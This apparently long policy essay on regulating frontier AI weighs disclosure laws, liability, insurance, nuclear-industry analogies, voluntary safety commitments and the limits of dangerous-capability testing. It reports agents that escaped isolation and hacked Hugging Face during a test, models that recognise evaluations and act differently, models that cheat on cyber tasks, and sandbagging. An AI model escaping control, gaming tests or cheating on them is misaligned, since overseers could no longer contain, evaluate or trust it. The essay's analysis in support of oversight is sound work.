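Disclosure duties expose developers to penalties for some kinds of dishonesty. Before SB 53, Northgate, the imaginary developer of the Heron model, could have promised to test Heron for cyberattacks and then quietly skipped the tests. It now risks one fine for breaking its own framework and another for misleading statements about its compliance. An employee who knows the tests were skipped can tell the attorney general. Disclosure also helps customers, since a hospital that reads about a flaw in Heron can disconnect its agents without waiting for an official to act.

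But Northgate can change the promise. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reason for it. Northgate could apparently drop the cyber tests on 1 March, release Heron the next day, and publish the change and its reason at the end of the month. The fines are also small. If Heron makes a profit of $5.5 million a day, as assumed earlier, it would earn back a $1 million fine in less than five hours.

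Some of the most useful information may never reach a regulator. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July test in which OpenAI measured the hacking abilities of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

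OpenAI disclosed the attack, but SB 53 may not have required it to do so. Under that law, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Theft of a model's parameters also counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, when a report is much less useful as a warning.

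The EU has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of the RubyGems incident in May 2026, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. It recommends reading the law in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

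The office that receives a report may be unable to do much about it, even if the report is complete. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass a warning to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model. Narayan suggests that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would help officials notice patterns across incidents. Someone would still need the legal power to respond, such as the FRONTIER Act's authority to issue emergency orders.

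### Shavell's four tests

Liability gives a developer a reason to act on what it knows, even if no regulator knows it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Published safety standards can help a court decide what reasonable care means. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that even voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the federal agency NIST, may carry legal weight. A company that follows industry practice can still be negligent. In a 1932 case, an American court found tugboat owners negligent for lacking working radio receivers, although most tugs had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

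Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) proposes four tests for when liability works better than safety rules: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Two imaginary failures show how much the answers depend on the type of harm. In the first, a Heron agent deletes a wholesaler's order records and causes $20 million of losses. In the second, purchasing agents from many developers share a flaw, and hospitals across a continent run out of medicines.

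**Knowledge.** Northgate knows Heron better than any official, and the wholesaler knows whether it has backups. Under liability, each can act on that knowledge without waiting for a rule. In the medicine shortage, Northgate still knows Heron best but cannot see how rivals' agents will respond to it. A regulator that collected data from every developer might see the danger before they do. No regulator collects such data today, which weakens the case for regulation but also shows why disclosure matters.

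**Ability to pay.** Northgate can easily pay $20 million, so it has good reason to prevent that loss. But the shortage could kill thousands of people and cost more than every developer involved is worth, so none of them could pay for it in full.

The wholesaler has a contract, a record of what the agent did and an obvious company to sue. After the shortage, by contrast, lawyers would struggle to trace the failure to one developer. Many of the affected businesses would have no claim at all, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over defective software sold after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can use it. The Commission abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025.

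**Administrative cost.** Society pays for a lawsuit only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator must inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. This favours using liability for a loss like the wholesaler's. But mass litigation is expensive. RAND found that injured people received only about 42 cents of every dollar spent on American asbestos litigation. When the potential loss is in the trillions, the cost of running a regulator matters much less.

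Shavell thought that the first and last tests generally favour liability, that the other two favour regulation, and that the best policy often combines them. For AI, the four tests support leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts, but give much less support to relying on courts to prevent a failure across a whole network.

### A $10 trillion loss and a $1 trillion company

The most serious problem for liability is that companies have limited assets. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Other people would bear the remaining 90 per cent of the expected harm, even if the courts worked perfectly.

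A negligence rule can lead a company to take precautions it would refuse under strict liability. Suppose an $8 billion safety measure would halve the chance of the disaster, saving society an expected $50 billion. Under strict liability, the company would refuse, because the measure would only cut its expected payment from $10 billion to $5 billion. Under negligence, taking the measure would count as reasonable care, and the company would owe nothing if disaster struck anyway. It would agree, because the measure would save it the full $10 billion.

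A negligence rule therefore makes a company with limited assets take more care. But victims would receive nothing from a careful company, and a measure costing $20 billion would still not be worthwhile for the company. The rule also works only if a court can tell, after a catastrophe, which precautions the company should have taken.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested a way round this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, so the company would pay while it still had the money.

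In the example, damages for near misses would have to make up the missing $90 billion of expected harm. If the company has a 20 per cent chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, the award should be $450 billion, because 20 per cent of $450 billion is $90 billion. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the award rises to $1.8 trillion, which the company cannot pay. A company worth W that has a probability p of causing a loss L can pay the required award only if the chance of such a near miss is at least p(L − W)/W. In the example, that minimum is 9 per cent, nine times the probability of the disaster.

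Some catastrophes may give no such warning. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. A near miss could cost a company hundreds of billions of dollars, so companies would have a strong reason to hide one.

American courts would probably resist awards of this size too. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the near miss caused $100 million of harm, an award of $450 billion would be 4,500 times the compensation. Legislators could try to solve this by making the payment a regulatory penalty, but a regulator would then have to estimate the chance and size of the disaster, much as a licensing agency would.

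### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. Insurers would have reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more, so developers would pay for risk before any accident. This works only if insurers can tell how careful a developer is. If they charge every developer the same price, insurance can make developers less careful, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes.

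A large enough policy may not exist. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had well under $1 trillion of capital in total in 2025. Even if they offered the $1 trillion company another $500 billion of cover, the amount that it and its insurers could expect to pay would rise from $10 billion to $15 billion, still only 15 per cent of the expected harm.

Insurers also depend on claims not arriving all at once. They can cover house fires because most houses do not burn in the same year, but thousands of businesses may run agents on the same AI model. In 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses together. That year, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some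 business policies. Compulsory insurance might still improve safety for ordinary accidents, which insurers can price from experience. But a law requiring full cover for catastrophes could amount to a ban on development, because no insurer would sell that cover.

### The nuclear liability pool

The US Congress addressed a similar problem with nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of each large reactor must now carry $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the operator's liability. After a major release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

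An AI pool could pay victims without deciding whose agent started a network failure. Members would share the cost of each other's accidents, so they would have reason to watch one another. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping liability for developers whose safety practices are certified. They would also apply to AI developers the principle that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. Northgate would then pay if criminals stole a poorly guarded copy of Heron and used it in an attack.

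But $16 billion is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the total cost of Fukushima, including decommissioning, at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion. A pool of AI developers would also have far fewer members to share the bill. If six companies each promised $100 billion, the pool would cover 6 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

A cap could also make developers less careful. If the $1 trillion company's contribution to the pool replaced its ordinary liability, the most it could lose from its own disaster would fall from $1 trillion to $100 billion, and its expected payment would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Charging riskier members more would restore some of the incentive to be careful, but somebody would have to measure the risk. A low cap is workable in the nuclear industry partly because safety there does not depend on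 liability alone. An American reactor operator needs a federal licence as well as insurance.

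## Do voluntary safety promises survive competition?

Defenders of self-regulation expect developers to keep costly safety promises, while supporters of licensing expect competition to weaken those promises. In the earlier example, two developers both skipped testing for fear of losing business to the other. Writing this problem as a simple game shows how large a penalty would solve it. Suppose Northgate and a rival have each promised to test their next model thoroughly. The table gives their payoffs, with Northgate's first.

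| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Northgate tests** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Northgate skips** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

Northgate gets 2 more by skipping testing than by testing if its rival tests, and 1 more if its rival skips. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had kept their promises.

An expected penalty above 2 reverses this, because a company never gains more than 2 by skipping tests. If a regulator catches only one in five companies that skip, the fine must exceed 10. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, each company prefers to test only if the other skips, so probably just one of them will test.

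Promises can also hold without fines if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company tests until the other skips, and then never tests again. A company that skips gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so keeping the promise is the better choice if the chance of another round is always more than one half. This requires that each company notices when the other skips, and that neither believes the next model will settle the race.

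### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends when one of several teams builds the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

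Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

s = μ / (en), or complete safety if μ is at least en

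The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1.5 and enmity e = 1, it is 25 per cent for two teams and 70 per cent for five. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with e = 1, the risk rises from 25 to 50 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and to about 52 per cent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to catch up, and a leader with a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. This result applies only to knowledge of capability, which limits what it implies for disclosure laws. Knowledge of rivals' precautions can make the race safer, because companies in the repeated game need it to hold each other to a promise.

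These percentages are not forecasts. The model has no fines or second chances and assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Real developers release one AI model after another, and the company in second place still has customers.

### What companies did after promising

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Companies scored 53 per cent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and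 Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports. By contrast, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell those models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

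This is roughly what the testing game would predict, but a zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. The fiercest competitors, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Competition evidently did not stop companies from carrying out the less demanding items on the list, though the study cannot show whether they would have done the same without promising.

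At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Lily Stelling and three colleagues rated those frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The low scores therefore partly reflect a demanding standard, but companies also lacked practices that their rivals had already adopted.

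Competition may have weakened safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, but outsiders could not check whether the faster tests would have caught what the slower ones did. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and said it would publicly acknowledge any such change.

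### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, made a stronger promise: the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the version that replaced it the policy's most significant update yet.

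That version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic blames a "collective action problem": if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

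Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. This second commitment resembles the strategy that works in the repeated game, but it does not apply if even one of those competitors is too secretive to provide the evidence. If each of five competitors independently had an 80 per cent chance of providing it, the chance that all five would do so is only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

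In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too. In the July version, it says it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for careless rivals. California's SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks.

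The prospect of competition was enough for Anthropic to change its promise. By its own account, the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Its argument could still be right, since a lone pause achieves little if a careless rival's model causes the disaster anyway. But a pause also removes one source of danger, and if two unsafe models each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, holding one back roughly halves the total risk. Anthropic fears that a pause would make the world less safe, which it has a commercial interest in believing. For that to be true, its absence would have to make its rivals considerably more dangerous, which is possible.

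### Models that companies held back

AI companies have sometimes held back models when no rule required it. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. It lost little revenue by waiting, as hardly anyone was paying for language models then. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

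Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 is better evidence than GPT-2, because by then a frontier model was worth a great deal of money. But restricting access cost Anthropic less than withdrawing the model would have, and it gave large customers something they badly wanted. The harder test would come when a rival offered everyone a similar model. The government imposed its own restrictions on Anthropic's models that June, so it is hard to know how long voluntary restraint would have lasted.

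### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary promises. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main American trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

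In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners join a voluntary scheme, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

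Firms with worse records than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence for no benefit is clearer than the evidence for harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that Responsible Care had not caused.

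King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care acted as a "smoke screen", making good and bad firms look alike to outsiders. Companies can still profit from such a programme before it improves safety. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports later research suggesting that Responsible Care raised chemical firms' share prices by calming public fears. Barnett and King also found signs that it reduced spillovers from participants to the wider industry.

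The programme did get stricter. The industry told its critics in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King's later research found that participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. That is encouraging for voluntary schemes, but the improvement followed years of criticism based on emissions data that companies had to publish by law.

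### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American nuclear utility joined. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies. It reported that a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, inspects each site every two years. Each inspection takes five or six weeks, including preparation and the report.

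Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them the grade of every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site gets a 4 must explain why on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). The public never sees the grades. INPO once distributed its inspection reports throughout the industry, but its inspectors softened their language, so it began sending each report only to the plant's owner. AI disclosure laws could likewise make evaluators less frank if everything they write becomes public.

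INPO's hardest early case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including workers asleep on the job. Management resisted for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

The industry's reactors produced about 91 per cent of their potential output in 2010, up from less than half in the early 1970s, and the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell. Taylor and Wolak attribute much of the improvement to INPO, but also credit mergers and prices that rewarded reliable plants. Every utility belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. This makes the evidence for INPO's success less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care was ineffective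 in its early years.

### Which of INPO's advantages AI companies have

| Condition | Chemical firms in the 1990s | Nuclear utilities under INPO | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | About 160, with many firms outside | 26, with none outside | Perhaps a dozen, but with foreign rivals outside |
| Shared fate | Partly, through the industry's reputation | Yes; one accident could close every plant | Partly; an accident may bring new rules for all but send customers to rivals |
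| Little competition for customers | No | Yes, at first | No |
| Inspection by peers | No | Every two years | No regular inspections |
| Insurer behind the scheme | No | Yes | No |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Not for the programme's own codes | Yes, with power to close a plant | Partly; the EU can restrict a model, while American states mainly impose fines |

AI developers most resemble INPO's members in being few, but their fates are less closely tied. After Three Mile Island, the head of Detroit Edison told other executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The public could get electricity from other sources, so one more accident might have ended nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments cannot easily do without. AI is becoming more like banking as hospitals and businesses come to depend on it.

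Competition is probably the most important difference. Ellis (2015), who had run INPO, explains in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that utilities served separate regions and competed less than companies elsewhere. In the testing game, these utilities had little chance of the payoff of 7 that a company gets by overtaking a careful rival. Taylor and Wolak warn that wholesale electricity markets could bring that temptation back. In Texas in the summer of 2011, prices reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price, shutting down a 1,000-megawatt reactor for safety checks would cost its owner nearly $3 million an hour.

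Rivalry also makes peer inspection harder. Ellis notes that nuclear utilities used essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn training methods worth billions of dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI did test each other's public models in 2025, but this was far less intrusive than an INPO inspection. Under the White House Accord, outside auditors will do the checking instead of rivals.

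Nuclear utilities also have a financial reason to listen to INPO. Their mutual insurer charges owners of highly rated plants less, and it requires the utilities it covers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No utility has ever left INPO. AI developers have no such insurer. A legislature could require insurance for ordinary accidents and have a regulator back the industry's inspections. Removing the reward for reaching the market first would be much harder, so an AI version of INPO would need heavier penalties than the nuclear industry did.

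## Can tests show that a model is safe enough to license?

Heavier penalties deter unsafe releases only if somebody can tell which releases are unsafe. A licensing agency needs that ability even more, because it must approve or refuse a model before there is any record of harm to examine.

### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model, or a person using it, performs a task that would matter in a real attack or accident. The simplest kind is an exam, for example in virology. The volunteer trials in developers' safety frameworks are more realistic, especially when novices work through the main steps of a simulated attack, as in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

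Comparing volunteers with and without the model matters because much dangerous information is already public. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training took an hour to get chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. Models have improved greatly since then, but a test with no comparison group would still overstate what they add.

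Small trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 5 of 50 novices complete a simulated attack without Heron, Northgate's imaginary model, and 10 of 50 complete it with Heron. Heron seems to add 10 percentage points to the success rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24, so Heron might not help or might more than triple a novice's chance of success.

A failed attempt proves even less. It shows only that these testers, with these prompts, tools and time, did not get the model to succeed. Drawing out a model's full ability is called "elicitation", and it matters enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online discussion of that 2024 model, includes a warning that outside testers with shallow access may miss abilities that users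 later find with more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let some outside testers turn off its safety filters.

### Twenty dangerous models in a thousand

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
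| Passed | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A regulator that refuses every flagged model blocks 16 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, and still approves 4 dangerous ones. A flagged model has only a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with about 0.45 per cent for a model that passes.

Even so, the test is very useful for some decisions. If a model would bring a benefit of $100 billion and a disaster would cost $5 trillion, as assumed earlier, a regulator should refuse any model with a risk of disaster above about 2 per cent. Before the test, every model's estimated risk is almost exactly at that limit. Afterwards, the estimate is well below the limit for models that passed and well above it for those that were flagged. But if the disaster would cost $50 trillion, the limit falls to 0.2 per cent, and the regulator should refuse even the models that passed.

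The regulator could give those 886 models a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second will catch about three of the remaining four dangerous models but will also wrongly flag another 88 safe ones. If both tests have the same blind spot, the second may catch none of the four and still flag the 88 safe models.

Nobody knows these error rates for frontier models. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers need models already known to be dangerous. They can train a model to hide an ability and see whether testers find it, but an ability hidden this way may be easier or harder to find than a hidden ability that arises by itself. Guha and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk, so two competent testers may disagree about what counts as a dangerous model.

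### Models that suspect a test

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Good behaviour in such a test therefore gives a regulator evidence mostly of how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

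If half of the dangerous models in the example recognised the test and behaved well, the test would catch 8 dangerous models instead of 16. The chance that a passing model was dangerous would triple to about 1.3 per cent, but the regulator would see only a slightly higher pass rate.

However, a model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently, and suspicion can make it look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. Giving it the correct purpose and giving it a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

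A small experiment on a newer model, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), had a different result. Adding one sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but cut the previous version's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the size and direction of the error vary between models, a regulator cannot correct for it by adjusting every score by a fixed amount. The problem extends to Chinese models, whose awareness of tests rose in a few months from almost nothing to near the American level, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

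Tests of what a model can do are less vulnerable than tests of what it will do, because a model would have to underperform deliberately to hide an ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, up to late 2025, AISI had sometimes seen models do this when prompted to, but never spontaneously.

Cheating can inflate a model's scores. AISI ran five frontier models 475 times each on cyber tasks with set limits, and every model tried banned shortcuts such as searching the web for the answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. A regulator who did not read the transcripts might credit a model with a hacking skill it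 lacked and overlook its willingness to break the rules.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving produce meaningful evidence. The report concludes that today's oversight methods largely work for today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to erode.

### Saturated benchmarks and changing models

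A developer that wants to show a model is safe needs an upper limit on its abilities. A hard benchmark provides one as long as the model fails most of it. Once models solve nearly all of the benchmark, a high score shows only that they are at least that good. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that leading developers justify their releases partly by such upper limits, while the tests that could provide them are running out.

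The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take an expert 12 hours. But the tests had few tasks of that length, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a licensing law had set its threshold at a 40-hour working week, the regulator could not have told whether the model exceeded it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

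A test result can also go out of date before the model goes on general sale. In May 2026, a month after AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, it tested a newer one on two simulated networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version broke through the harder network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Customers can also raise a model's abilities. Guha and colleagues describe how further training, better prompts or new software tools can lift a model past a threshold after a regulator has decided that it falls below. Retesting after every change would catch more of these cases, but it would also delay updates that fix faults.

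### Compute thresholds

Testing is expensive, so a law also needs a way to choose which models to test. Most American proposals use a compute threshold. A developer can estimate a model's training computation in advance with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the threshold of 10^26 in the American state laws.

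Compute's great advantage is that a regulator can act on it before a dangerous model exists. A compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms that could not afford a large training run. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as an initial filter that identifies models that deserve a closer look without deciding whether they are dangerous.

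Proposals disagree on where to set the compute threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10^24 operations as the most cautious choice but warns that it may burden developers needlessly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, in which outright bans begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it arbitrary.

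In December 2026 Kaplan confirmed that most of that year's Claude models fell below 10^26, and said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. These errors weaken the claim that compute is easy to verify. An inspector with access to a developer's records could get a more accurate figure, but the law would have to provide that access.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A tenfold cut in the threshold would therefore offset roughly two years of efficiency gains.

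Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which operations are counted. Developers often make a small model by training it on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. If the larger model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 10^24, the small model is far below the American threshold when only its own training is counted. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the two figures, which would put the small model above the threshold.

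### Capability, spending and company size

| Threshold | When a regulator can apply it | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A developer can calculate it in advance | Efficiently trained models; gains from tools and from extra computation in use |
| Measured capability | Once there is a model to test | It is closest to the danger | Abilities that testers fail to draw out |
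| Spending on AI | Before training, from company accounts | It covers everything a large developer builds, including models for internal use | Dangerous models that are cheap to make |
| Company revenue | At any time, from company accounts | It spares start-ups | Well-funded developers with little to sell |

A capability threshold can become outdated as quickly as a compute threshold. Guha and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal that would have used a score of 1300 on the SAT, the American college admissions exam, to help identify advanced models. GPT-4 had already beaten that score in 2023. A regulator also cannot use a capability test to choose which models to test, because the result exists only after the test.

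It makes more sense to use the measures in sequence. A developer that passed either a compute or a spending threshold would have to submit its models for testing, and the results would determine its further duties. Making either threshold sufficient would leave fewer gaps than requiring both, since an efficient training run can fall below the compute threshold and a small laboratory below the spending threshold. Revenue is a poor guide to danger but a reasonable basis for setting fees and fines.

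### Who would run the tests

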